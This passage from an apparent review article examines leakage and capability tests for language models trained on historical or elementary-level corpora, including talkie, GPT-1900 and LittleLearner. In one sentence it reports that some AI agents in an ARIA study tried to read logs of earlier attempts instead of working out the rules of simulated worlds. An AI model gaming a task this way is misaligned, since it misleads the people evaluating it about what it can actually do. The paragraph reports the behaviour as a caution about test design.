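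The same Gemini model then graded the historical models' answers. The strict criterion required the correct year and at least one correct fact that was not in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the additional fact. A correct answer shows historical knowledge if the event happened before the cutoff, but suggests leakage if it happened later.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
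|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

(The set of 1,030 examples is the first 1,000 plus 30 longer dialogues.)

Leakage was at most 0.1% under the strict criterion (one of TypewriterLM's 1,168 later events) and at most 0.9% under the relaxed one (about nine of talkie's 1,025). Some of those nine may be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge, since the relaxed criterion does not require the year.

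### Why low recall hides leakage

A model can fail to answer a question about an event that was in its corpus. Talkie's chat version failed on almost half of the events before its cutoff even under the relaxed criterion, and some of its failures on later events may have the same cause. If it recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, the share of later events it had learned about would be

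$$\frac{\text{later events recalled}}{\text{share of earlier events recalled}} = \frac{0.9\%}{0.533} \approx 1.7\%$$

This assumption is only illustrative. A well-known event from before 1930 probably appears in many books in talkie's corpus, while a leaked event may appear in a single misdated file. The model would then recall leaked events less readily, and the true share would be higher than estimated. Lucky guesses would have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high.

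Such estimates are very uncertain. For TypewriterLM, the same calculation gives 6.6% for the base model, 1.5% for the version trained on 1,030 examples and 3.0% for the other version. All three have the same pretraining corpus, so most of this variation must come from the small number of correct answers and from differences in how readily each version recalls what it learned.

The test provides almost no evidence about leakage in the weakest models. The model trained on London texts recalled none of the later events, but under the strict criterion it recalled none of the earlier ones either. Results can also change from run to run. In a previous run, talkie's chat version correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, yet its strict leakage score in the table is zero.

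Developers could measure the missing recall rate by planting a few copies of each of several invented events in the corpus, much as Wei and colleagues did with invented biographies. If the model recalled 10% of the events that appeared once, a leakage score of 0.9% would suggest more leakage than if it recalled half.

### A Polish corpus that ends in 1918

The *Wieszcz-XIX* corpus contains 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and periodicals. Before training, the developer searched the collected text for later material and found Hitler's name in 331 documents and the word "copyright" in 641.

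Later dates also caused false alarms. One old encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a loan agreement from 1908 ran until 1968. The developer therefore treated later dates as evidence of later text only if the spelling also looked modern. For example, many printers before 1918 wrote *komisya* for "commission", while the later standard is *komisja*. Modern spelling was not enough on its own either, since some newspapers of the period already used it.

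The developer also checked where the files came from. Of 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, 13 were scans from lending collections of modern editions, and the catalogue dates had flagged none of them. In total, the developer excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, including 418 duplicates.

Some later text remained in the corpus. After training, the developer checked library records for the transcribed literary works and found that 90 of them, all translations, were certainly later. These make up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every translation and original work by someone who lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38% for this source. The scanned documents may also contain later text that has no telltale words or dates.

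The models trained on this corpus have up to 349 million parameters. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The first set of test words included some that the filter had searched for, which could have exaggerated the difference. But the gap was just as large for 14 words that the filter had never used, such as the Polish words for "penicillin" and "radar".

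Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. This mistake is consistent with training data that contains no later knowledge, but a model this small would probably fail to recall most leaked facts anyway.

### When a leak looks like foresight

A leak in a historical model often produces an odd answer that an attentive reader can spot, but in financial forecasting it produces a correct prediction. Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past data, for example by giving a model the news of 2007 and checking whether it predicts a crisis. A model trained on text about the crash of 2008 may appear to foresee it. Economists call this lookahead bias.

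Several teams have therefore trained series of models with yearly cutoffs. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) presents the ChronoGPT base models. Yan and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest yearly models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

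Dating is easier for recent web text. Yan and colleagues used the date on which a crawler downloaded each page. A page may be much older than that date but cannot be newer, so the error does not let later text into the corpus. The date on which a serial began can let later text in, because subsequent issues are newer than that date.

He et al. tested the ChronoGPT models on six presidential elections and six major events. The models correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events. Because they recalled the earlier events, their failures on the later ones are stronger evidence against a leak than talkie's failures. But the 76 prompts repeat the same few events across many models, so the test would miss a leak about anything else.

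To measure what later knowledge adds to a forecast, Yan and colleagues had models rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They compared the rating s₁ from the previous year's model with the rating s₂ from the 2024 model, which had trained on text from after most of the headlines. They then fitted the next day's return as

$$\beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 (s_2 - s_1) = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,s_1 + \beta_2 s_2$$

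leaving out terms for the company and the date. They found a positive β₂, worth 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) of return per standard deviation, and interpreted it as the effect of lookahead bias.

This interpretation has a problem, because β₂, the weight of the second rating, could be positive even if neither model knew the future. Two models that misread different headlines can predict better together than either does alone. The missing control is a second model with the same early cutoff. The direct comparison is less striking, with the early models' ratings worth 28.3 basis points and the 2024 model's worth 33.0. Part of that difference could come from the 2024 model's slightly better general ability.

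A model may appear to forecast successfully without any leak. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff reached an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about. Good and bad years come in clusters, so a model's general associations with certain dates can match them by chance. Models should therefore be compared with a model that had no access to the outcomes, rather than with random guessing. Six of seven modern models beat such a baseline.

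Arunkumar and colleagues added the models' readings of central-bank documents to an economic forecast and could not detect any benefit from the models' memory of later text. Models trained on later text reduced the error in growth forecasts by at most a few percent compared with models that weren't. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9–13%, so it would have missed a smaller benefit.

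## Can a model without modern physics find it? GPT-1900

A historical model trained on text about relativity can appear to have discovered it, just as a forecasting model can appear to predict a crash that its training data describes. This matters for a test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Hassabis suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he proposed this as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. He argued that finding the right question is much harder than answering it, and that the AI systems available when he spoke would clearly fail the test.

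The cutoff year changes what the model has to work out for itself. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. In 1911 he calculated that gravity bends light. A model trained on the physics journals of those years would get much of its starting point from Einstein. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, where the model has to arrive at the results of Einstein's 1905 papers. That cutoff excludes all his important work, though Max Planck had already proposed in December 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts.

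This test doesn't work on an ordinary model, because its training corpus is full of relativity. Disguising the theory does not help, since the model tested in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* recognised relativity even with every name hidden. Examiners could use an unsolved problem instead, but they wouldn't know the answer either. If the corpus ends early enough, they can use a problem whose answer they know and the model should not.

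### How Hla built the models

Michael Hla tried a version of the test in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). His main model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 22 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1900, a thousandth of the K2 corpus. By the rule of thumb used for talkie, training took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/47 of talkie's.

To keep out later physics, Hla removed an entire document if it named Einstein, used an unmistakably later word such as "photon", or mentioned five or more dates after 1900. Words such as "quantum" and "nuclear" have older meanings, so he removed a document for using them only if at least three appeared together.

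He then trained the model further in several steps:

1. The model trained on a collection of old physics texts.
2. It learned to answer questions from example conversations that a modern model had written. mhla, in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* (mhla is Hla's user name on Hugging Face), gives their number as 32,489, after the removal of conversations with strong opinions.
3. It practised on physics problems, and a modern model scored its answers. Training made high-scoring answers more likely.

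The problems presented experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model had to work out what was wrong with the old theory.

### The photoelectric effect

One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, and light below a certain frequency releases none, however bright it is. If light were a continuous wave, as most physicists of the time believed, brighter light should give each electron more energy.

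Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate portions, whose size depends on the frequency ν. The most energy an electron can have after leaving the metal is

$$K_{\max} = h\nu - W$$

Here h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single atoms. A portion of deep red light carries 1.8 electronvolts, so it can't free an electron. A portion of violet light carries 3.1, which leaves up to 0.8 for the electron's motion.

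Hla's model generated the answer that light is made up of definite quantities of energy. This is the central idea of Einstein's explanation, but it does not explain why red light ejects no electrons unless the size of each quantity depends on the light's frequency. That relation also lets a physicist predict the speed of the electrons under a colour that nobody has tried.

Hla himself thinks the model is probably repeating plausible words. Its general ability gives little reason to disagree. These are his models' scores on standard benchmarks:

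| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 0.140 |
| Before 1905 | 0.163 |
| Before 1964 | 0.190 |
| Modern web text | 0.260 |

A model that does so poorly on ordinary questions is unlikely to reason well about unexplained experiments. However, the table does not isolate the effect of the cutoff. According to mhla's *GPT-1905*, the model in the second row trained on about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as much text as GPT-1900. The web model also has the advantages that talkie's twin had, such as training text in the format of the tests.

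Hla had many versions to choose from. The collection *GPT-1900 Drafts*, by mhla, lists about 40 experimental versions from February and March 2026. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one of the published models comes from training step 385, where its score on the physics problems peaked at 0.58. The highest of many scores is usually partly luck, so testing the model on problems that weren't used to choose it would give a fairer score.

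### Texts that could have supplied the answer

A translator's foreword in one of the physics books mentioned relativity. Such a foreword is more dangerous than a misdated newspaper because the translator knows which of the book's ideas survived and what replaced the others, and may tell the reader. A filter cannot simply delete every document containing the word "relativity", because nineteenth-century philosophers wrote at length about the "relativity of knowledge".

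Automating the date check does not solve this. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model with a cutoff of 1543, the year Copernicus published his main work. A program rejects every work that the register dates after the cutoff, but a medieval text with a modern preface will pass if the register gives only the date of the original.

Hla's standard base model was certainly trained on some later text. He acknowledges this on the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, by mhla, a version he built from another base model with stricter exclusion. The cutoff for the added physics texts is also unclear. *Machina Mirabilis* describes them as older than 1900, but the page for the instruction-tuned model, from which Hla developed the physics models, gives a limit of 1905.

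Those five years matter for the photoelectric effect. Planck's proposal, which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses as an example of scientific discovery, was that matter exchanges energy in discrete amounts:

$$E = h\nu$$

Einstein applied Planck's idea to light itself. That was a large step, but a model that had read about the idea would have much less to work out.

Hla does not say which version produced the answers he reports. He has published both lines of models, so anyone can try the photoelectric prompt on the stricter one. If it answers equally well, the later texts probably do not explain his results.

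Even if modern physics were perfectly excluded, the corpus would still contain Isaac Newton's theory that light is a stream of small particles. Nineteenth-century textbooks explained this theory before describing why the wave theory had replaced it. In an 1881 lecture in London, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that electricity comes in definite elementary portions. A model could combine these two ideas into something very close to GPT-1900's answer without any concept of how energy depends on frequency.

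This would not be leakage, since Einstein could read Newton and Helmholtz too, and scientists make discoveries partly by combining old ideas. But it would make the answer less remarkable, much as seeing phrases like "a few days" in training made it less remarkable that a model learned "a beautiful five days" in Misra and Mahowald's grammar experiment.

### What the prompt gives away

The person who writes the prompt also knows the later physics and can reveal it to the model. Heinrich Hertz noticed the photoelectric effect in 1887, but Philipp Lenard found only in 1902 that brighter light does not make the emitted electrons faster. A prompt that mentions Lenard's finding gives a model with a 1900 cutoff a decisive fact from after that date.

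Choosing which fact to give the model also helps it. Physicists around 1900 faced many puzzling results, and some were errors. In 1903, for example, a French physicist announced a new radiation called N-rays, which does not exist, although several laboratories reported seeing it. Einstein had to judge which puzzles mattered, while Hla's model was given one that had turned out to matter and asked to explain why the old physics failed.

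Asking a model to find the flaw in the old theory assumes that there is one, which rules out a reasonable answer. Lenard thought that light only triggered the release of electrons that already had their energy, which would explain why brightness made no difference to their speed. A physicist of 1902 could defend this view, but the request gives the model a reason to look for a different explanation.

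*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) separates the ability to use given constraints from the ability to propose them, which the photoelectric prompt conflates. Its experiments gave models constraints that ruled out their usual answer to a task, and several models found a correct answer instead. The paper leaves open whether a model could propose the constraints itself. Hla's problems mostly test whether a model can use given constraints, while Hassabis was interested in whether it can find the question.

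An examiner could hide the useful observation among others that led nowhere, or let the model choose the experiments. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes having AI systems rediscover known breakthroughs. The system asks about experiments, and people answer only if the experiment would have been possible at the time. The examiners no longer pick the evidence, though they still know the outcome.

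### A judge that knows modern physics

The example conversations may have passed modern knowledge to GPT-1900, in the way described for talkie and TypewriterLM. The scores in the last stage of training are a less obvious route. Hla used an algorithm called REINFORCE, which in its basic form changes the parameters θ after each answer as follows:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

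Here x is the problem, y is the model's answer, r is the judge's score and b is a typical score. The change makes the answer more likely if r is higher than b, and less likely if r is lower.

The formula does not account for why the model gave an answer. If the model once writes "definite quantities" by chance, and a judge with knowledge of quantum theory scores the answer highly, the model will then use the phrase more often, including on problems where it makes no sense. The judge may also credit a vague sentence with an insight, because it can fill in the rest of the argument from its own knowledge.

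A model can learn modern answers from the judge's rankings without reading any modern text. If the judge ranks eight attempts at a problem and training favours the best, the choice conveys up to three bits of information (log₂ 8). This is a small amount, but it adds up over thousands of problems. The risk is greatest when the training problems concern the same discoveries as the final test.

Numerical predictions are much harder to flatter a judge with. For general relativity, one could ask by what angle the sun bends starlight that passes its edge. The theory gives

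$$\delta = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Einstein's calculation of 1911 gave only half of this, so a model could not copy the full value from anything printed by then. The orbit of Mercury would be a weaker test. Astronomers had already published its unexplained drift of about 43 arcseconds per century, and a model could adjust its theory until it produced that figure.

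### Why success and failure count differently

If GPT-1900 had failed on every problem, we would have learned almost nothing about larger models. A common rule of thumb for making the best use of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-1900 was trained on fewer than seven. We would expect a model this small and briefly trained to fail whether or not a much larger one could discover relativity.

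A success would be far more informative, provided the model had no other way to the answer. Given a right-sounding answer, the odds that it was a discovery are

$$\frac{\text{chance that the model works the idea out}}{\text{chance that it gets there some other way}}$$

Suppose a small model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working the idea out and a 1 in 20 chance of producing it through leakage, a hint in the prompt or luck. A right-sounding answer is then 50 times as likely to come from one of those three as from the model working it out. If cleaning the corpus cut the second chance to 1 in 40, the odds would still be 25 to 1 against a discovery.

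A larger model should be better at working things out, but it also needs fewer copies of a text to memorize it, as Wei and colleagues found with Hubble. A model a hundred times the size of GPT-1900 might retain a foreword that GPT-1900 did not. The exclusion therefore has to be stricter for larger models.

It also matters how many wrong answers a model gives for each right one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that, under their assumptions, a model that makes discoveries must also produce falsehoods at a proportional rate. If a share γ of its plausible new statements is true, then

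$$\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{falsehoods}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.1, the model produces nine plausible falsehoods for every discovery. A reader who sees only the discovery will overestimate the model, so experimenters should publish every answer the model gives to a prompt.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models on data in which they controlled how many facts occurred exactly once. Models trained on data with more of these facts made more discoveries in both fields tested, materials science and gene regulation. The discoveries were chemical formulas and DNA changes that exactly matched records newer than the models. A new theory of light would be much harder to grade, because many different sentences could express it.

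### Whether to build a larger one

Levine and colleagues hope to collect a trillion tokens, about 45 times as much text as GPT-1900 had. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue that the test would be valuable either way. A success would show a path to AI that helps find new theories. If models could rediscover old theories but found no comparable new ones, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test.

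They wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet made a discovery in physics by introducing a new principle or mathematical framework. Models have since contributed to a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that the result is a construction in which a solution breaks down after a finite time. Mathematicians had long asked whether this could happen, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had made it a prize problem in 2000, so the result does not settle Hassabis's point about finding the question.

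Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind would expect a historical model to fail even if it were larger and trained on more old text. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that language models lack the mechanism for the leap from experience to new basic assumptions. In his view, Einstein started from the imagined experience of a person in a falling lift. He did not reach general relativity by compressing data, since no decisive experiment had contradicted Newton. Other researchers dispute the mechanism Zahavy proposes, and a clean success by a historical model would be strong evidence against his view.

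According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objects that matching Einstein would show superintelligence rather than general intelligence, because almost no human could do it. This is a good reason not to require every system to pass the test before calling it generally intelligent, but a weaker reason not to run the experiment, which could also include easier discoveries.

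The supply of relevant text is a more practical problem. Another hundred billion tokens of English newspapers would add little physics, and much of what Einstein read was in German. A serious attempt would need good transcriptions of the German and French journals. There are also few discoveries of this kind, and developers who tune their models on them will soon have none left for an unbiased test.

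Tests in invented worlds with hidden laws cost less than training a model on a historical corpus, since researchers can make new worlds and use the strongest current models. But the answers can still leak. When ARIA (2026), a British research agency, had AI agents work out the rules of simulated worlds, some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead. Current models have also been trained on modern physics and its methods, and would use them in any invented world, so only a historical corpus can show whether a model could discover laws without that training.

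Before anyone pays for a larger model, talkie could be tested. Its corpus runs to the end of 1930 and must contain many accounts of relativity and the photoelectric effect. If talkie cannot explain these results after training on those accounts, a model of the same size with an earlier cutoff has little chance of finding the explanations alone. If that model failed, its size would be a more likely reason than the missing texts.

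## A model trained only on primary-school material: LittleLearner

In August 2026, Li and colleagues presented LittleLearner, a model with 5 billion parameters that they trained from scratch on LittleCurriculum, 88 billion tokens of web text at the level of American elementary school. They restricted the corpus by difficulty rather than by date. A cutoff date does not limit how difficult a text may be, and Talkie's corpus, which ends in 1930, still includes advanced mathematics and physics.

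The corpus covers kindergarten to Grade 5 (K–5), when children are about 5 to 11 years old. In this section, "advanced" means anything that American schools teach later. For mathematics and English, the researchers took the boundary from the Common Core State Standards, which list what pupils should learn in each grade. The standards also order the later material by grade, so a tester can see whether the model gets as far as Grade 6, 7 or 8.

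### Five filters

The source was FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. A language model could have judged the level of every text in it, but at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash this would have cost

$$6.95 \text{ billion texts} \times \$0.0066 \approx \$46 \text{ million}$$

Running even the cheapest of the three sets of prompts included in this price, at $0.0014 per text, would have cost almost $10 million. The researchers therefore had Gemini label only a sample of the texts and trained cheaper programs on those labels.

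The first filter uses the ages at which people learn words, which psychologists have published for 30,000 English words. About 10% of the words in FineWeb-Edu are not on the list, so the researchers estimated ages for these words from how common they are, since people tend to learn common words earlier. The filter drops a text if more than 5% of its words have an age above 12, so a 200-word text can contain ten such words and still pass. This measure separated the grades better than standard readability formulas, but not well enough to use alone.

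In the second stage, Gemini labelled each text in the sample as elementary school, middle school, high school or beyond school. The researchers used several prompts and took the majority label. They settled ties in favour of the higher level, because an advanced text in the corpus would harm the experiment more than losing a suitable one. They then trained fastText, a small, fast classifier, on these labels and used it to sort the full collection.

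The fastText classifier and the word ages agreed on the level of about 266 million texts. A second classifier, ModernBERT, which takes 50 times as much compute to run, then checked these texts. One text it rejected was a newspaper article, written for parents, about a boy who had put a Lego brick up his nose.

Formulas are too rare in web text for the classifiers to learn much about them. The fourth filter therefore searches for fixed patterns such as equations with letters, exponents, integral signs and expressions like f(x), and discards any text with at least one match. This removed only about 0.1% of what was left.

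The remaining pool of about 100 billion tokens was larger than the researchers needed, so they used the surplus to make the boundary stricter. They gave each term w a score based on how often it occurs in advanced and in K–5 texts:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log_2 \frac{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in advanced texts}}{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in K–5 texts}}$$

A word that occurs 80 times per million tokens in advanced texts and five times per million in K–5 texts scores log₂(80/5), or 4. The fifth filter is more likely to remove texts that contain high-scoring terms. For example, it removed a page about Darwin Day, a celebration of science.

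The LittleLearner project has released these filters as the *LittleCurriculum Filter*, so anyone can apply them to other texts. According to the release notes, the classifiers estimate the level of a whole document, and a single sentence gives them little information. An advanced sentence in an otherwise simple page may therefore pass the filters, unless it contains a formula or a term that marks it as advanced.

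### Precision over coverage

Li and colleagues first tested the filters on 460 passages of known grade level from textbooks and school reading lists, which include both *Charlotte's Web* and *Macbeth*. The filters kept about 35% of the K–5 passages and none of the advanced ones. This was deliberate, because the researchers preferred to lose most of the suitable text rather than let in unsuitable text. The web is so large that 88 billion tokens still remained after filtering.

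A result of zero on a test this small does not rule out leaks. Even if all 460 passages had been advanced, filters that let through 0.6% of advanced text would have had about a 1 in 16 chance of keeping none of them. The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers had used these passages to choose the word-age measure for the first stage, although they kept them out of the classifiers' training data.

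The researchers then ran the filters unchanged on an outside collection, WeeBit, which consists of a children's magazine and revision pages for British schools. Of 6,000 passages for Grades 6 to 10, the filters kept 2.48%, or about 149. The researchers read these and found that roughly half were leftover web page text, such as menus, and a quarter were simple stories. Only three were clearly out of scope, covering fractions, the exterior angles of polygons and temperatures below zero. American schools start teaching fractions in Grade 3, so unless that passage went further, even human readers may disagree about what is in scope.

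These rates describe what happens to advanced passages, and the advanced share of the finished corpus can be much larger. Suppose a share π of the source texts is suitable, and the filters keep a share r of the suitable texts and a share f of the advanced ones. Then

$$\text{advanced share of the corpus} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

If one source text in 20 is suitable, r is 40%, and f is 0.05% (three passages in 6,000), then the advanced share is 2.3%, more than 40 times f. The one-in-20 figure is an illustration, because nobody has counted the suitable texts in FineWeb-Edu. But most educational web pages are for older readers, so even a very good filter has many chances to let an advanced text through.

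### How much text is 0.09%?

A search of the corpus itself avoids this problem. The researchers took 126 technical phrases from the standards for Grade 6 and above, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and left out phrases that shared words with the list of telltale terms. At least one phrase occurred in 0.09% of the retained passages. If these passages are of average length, they contain

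$$0.0009 \times 88 \text{ billion} \approx 79 \text{ million tokens}$$

For comparison, *KidLM-corpus*, a collection of writing for children from 21 sources, has 68 million tokens in total.

The true amount of advanced text could be lower, because a page that mentions kinetic energy once may explain it in words a ten-year-old would understand. It could also be higher, because a lesson on negative numbers may contain none of the 126 phrases.

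The school mathematics problems that Bordt and Pawelczyk added to their corpus also made up 0.09% of it, and they were enough to make the model much better at problems of that type. Those problems were all similar, though, while the matches in LittleCurriculum are probably spread over mathematics, science and English.

Advanced knowledge could also have entered indirectly. In the last phase of pretraining, 9% of the training text was material rewritten by Gemini, mostly mathematics. The researchers restricted the rewriting to K–5 content, but Gemini's knowledge extends far beyond that level. The released chat version had further training, which included 15,000 examples of general chat, according to LittleLearner's Hugging Face page for the model. The page describes only the mathematics examples as K–5.

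Li and colleagues know the rule they used to choose the training texts, and they have estimates of how often their filters failed to apply it. This is far more than anyone knows about most models, but it does not establish that a particular idea was absent from the texts. Their claim that the model's prior exposure is "fully known" is therefore too strong.

The model's behaviour suggests that the leaks did not teach it much. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, it answered that this is "a cat with two faces". It described E = mc² as the name of a mathematical constant and of a character from *Star Wars*. Its prediction error, measured in bits per byte, rises steadily as texts get harder, while its unfiltered twin's stays fairly flat. On K–5 text, LittleLearner has the lower error, at 0.536 bits per byte against 0.644, according to LittleLearner's page for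 the twin.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The researchers wanted a model with known limits because of a dispute about post-training. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics. Some researchers think it can give a model new abilities, while others think it mainly makes existing ones more reliable.

The second view rests largely on tests that give base models many attempts. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that existing base models solve nearly all the questions in widely used mathematics benchmarks when given 1,024 attempts at each. (Three members of that team also worked on LittleLearner.) A problem can count as solved even if the model rarely succeeds on it, as with talkie's 100 attempts at each Python exercise. Reinforcement learning could then make success more frequent without teaching the model anything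 new.

This argument does not explain why the base model succeeds. The model may have seen the solution in training, worked it out or guessed. LittleLearner cannot have learned much advanced mathematics in pretraining, so if it could do such mathematics after reinforcement learning, it would probably have learned it during that later training.

### Mathematics from grade to grade

Li and colleagues trained a twin of LittleLearner at each of three sizes (0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters). Each twin has the same design and was trained on the same number of tokens, but its text came from FineWeb-Edu without filtering. LittleLearner's corpus and the twins' corpus come from the same collection of modern web pages, so these models are more closely matched than talkie and its twin.

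The main test was MathCAMPS, a set of machine-written problems that each belong to one Common Core standard. To avoid misleading scores, the researchers removed problems that contained their own answer, which models got right up to 23 times as often as comparable ones. They also removed a Grade 6 standard whose problems were third-grade addition and subtraction. The remaining K–5 and advanced questions are about equally easy to read, so difficult wording is unlikely to explain a low score on the advanced ones.

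The 5-billion-parameter LittleLearner did about as well as its twin on K–5 problems. Above Grade 5 it fell behind gradually rather than suddenly, partly because some Grade 6 standards require pupils to do familiar arithmetic more fluently, which makes little difference to a model. LittleLearner was also better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first.

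More attempts did not close the gap, and beyond about 100 attempts both models solved hardly any additional problems. The size of the Grade 8 gap is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for 1,024 attempts. LittleLearner solves fewer than half as many problems as its twin in the main text, and about two-thirds as many in the appendix. Either way, with enough attempts it solves a considerable share of the Grade 8 problems that its twin can solve. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, although the researchers had removed the standards with the fewest possible answers.

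Making LittleLearner larger improved its scores mainly within K–5. Its scores rose somewhat in Grades 6 and 7 and stayed near zero in Grade 8. The smallest LittleLearner did better than its twin within K–5, probably because it did not have to use its limited capacity for algebra and calculus, but this advantage disappeared at the larger sizes.

### Training on harder problems

The researchers then post-trained LittleLearner and its twin in two stages, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. LittleLearner's examples were all K–5 material, including 108,000 word problems with worked solutions, and the twin's were unfiltered. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which works much like the REINFORCE algorithm that Hla used for GPT-1900 but compares each score with the average score of several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal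 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

One copy of LittleLearner was trained further on K–5 problems and another on problems from all grades. Both improved on K–5 problems but only slightly on more advanced ones, and including advanced problems in the training made no measurable difference. The twin improved considerably more on advanced problems, so the gap between it and LittleLearner widened.

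The selection of practice problems may explain part of this result. Every 150 to 300 steps, the researchers restricted the pool to problems that the model currently solved in at least one and at most 15 of 16 attempts. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting computation, but a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt gets into the pool with a probability of only

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

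At 0.1%, the probability is 1.6%. LittleLearner probably practised on few of the Grade 8 problems in its training set, so the two copies may have practised on more similar problems than their descriptions suggest.

LittleLearner's example answers were all K–5, so neither copy studied worked solutions to advanced problems. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could discover advanced methods by trial and error, not whether post-training could teach it those methods directly.

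### Worked examples in the prompt

The third experiment used prompts that contained three problems with worked solutions. The researchers wrote the solutions by hand in the style of a pupil who explains each step. They also tried solutions made up only of equations, and answers without any working. These are the scores of the 5-billion-parameter model after training on example answers:

| Examples in the prompt | K–5 | Advanced | Average length of reply |
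|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 characters |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 characters |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 characters |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 characters |

The model copied the form of the examples closely, but this helped it only a little, at best, within K–5. Shorter examples made it skip steps it needed. In a separate test, an explanation of the method written by Gemini made no difference.

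This is weak evidence that examples cannot teach the model advanced mathematics. According to the main text, every type of problem had its own examples, but the appendix describes handwritten solutions only for 43 K–5 standards. If the advanced problems came with K–5 examples, the prompts never included the method the model lacked. The table also has no scores for the twin. If full-sentence examples did not help the twin with advanced problems either, the likely cause would be that models of this size learn little from prompts, whatever their corpus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from prompts may be weaker in a 5-billion-parameter model than in the largest ones.

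### Missing parts and missing combinations

Larger models, post-training and examples all brought out what had been learned from the corpus but added little to it, which the project summarizes as "Elicitation, not acquisition". Other experiments with fully known training data show that whether a model gains new abilities or only makes better use of existing ones depends on what the base model can already do.

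Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied to 40217, F gives 02174, and G then gives 32174. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, with at least one of each kind. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B with one attempt per problem:

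| Taught before reinforcement learning | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% |
| F, G and 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| F, G and 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The model in the second row could carry out each operation perfectly but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never produced a complete solution that the software could reward. A few worked combinations were enough to change this. Gemma-3-1B reached 47.6% without any such examples. It too had solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but according to its logs, it had occasionally solved a training problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, likewise find that success depends on whether the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired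 behaviour.

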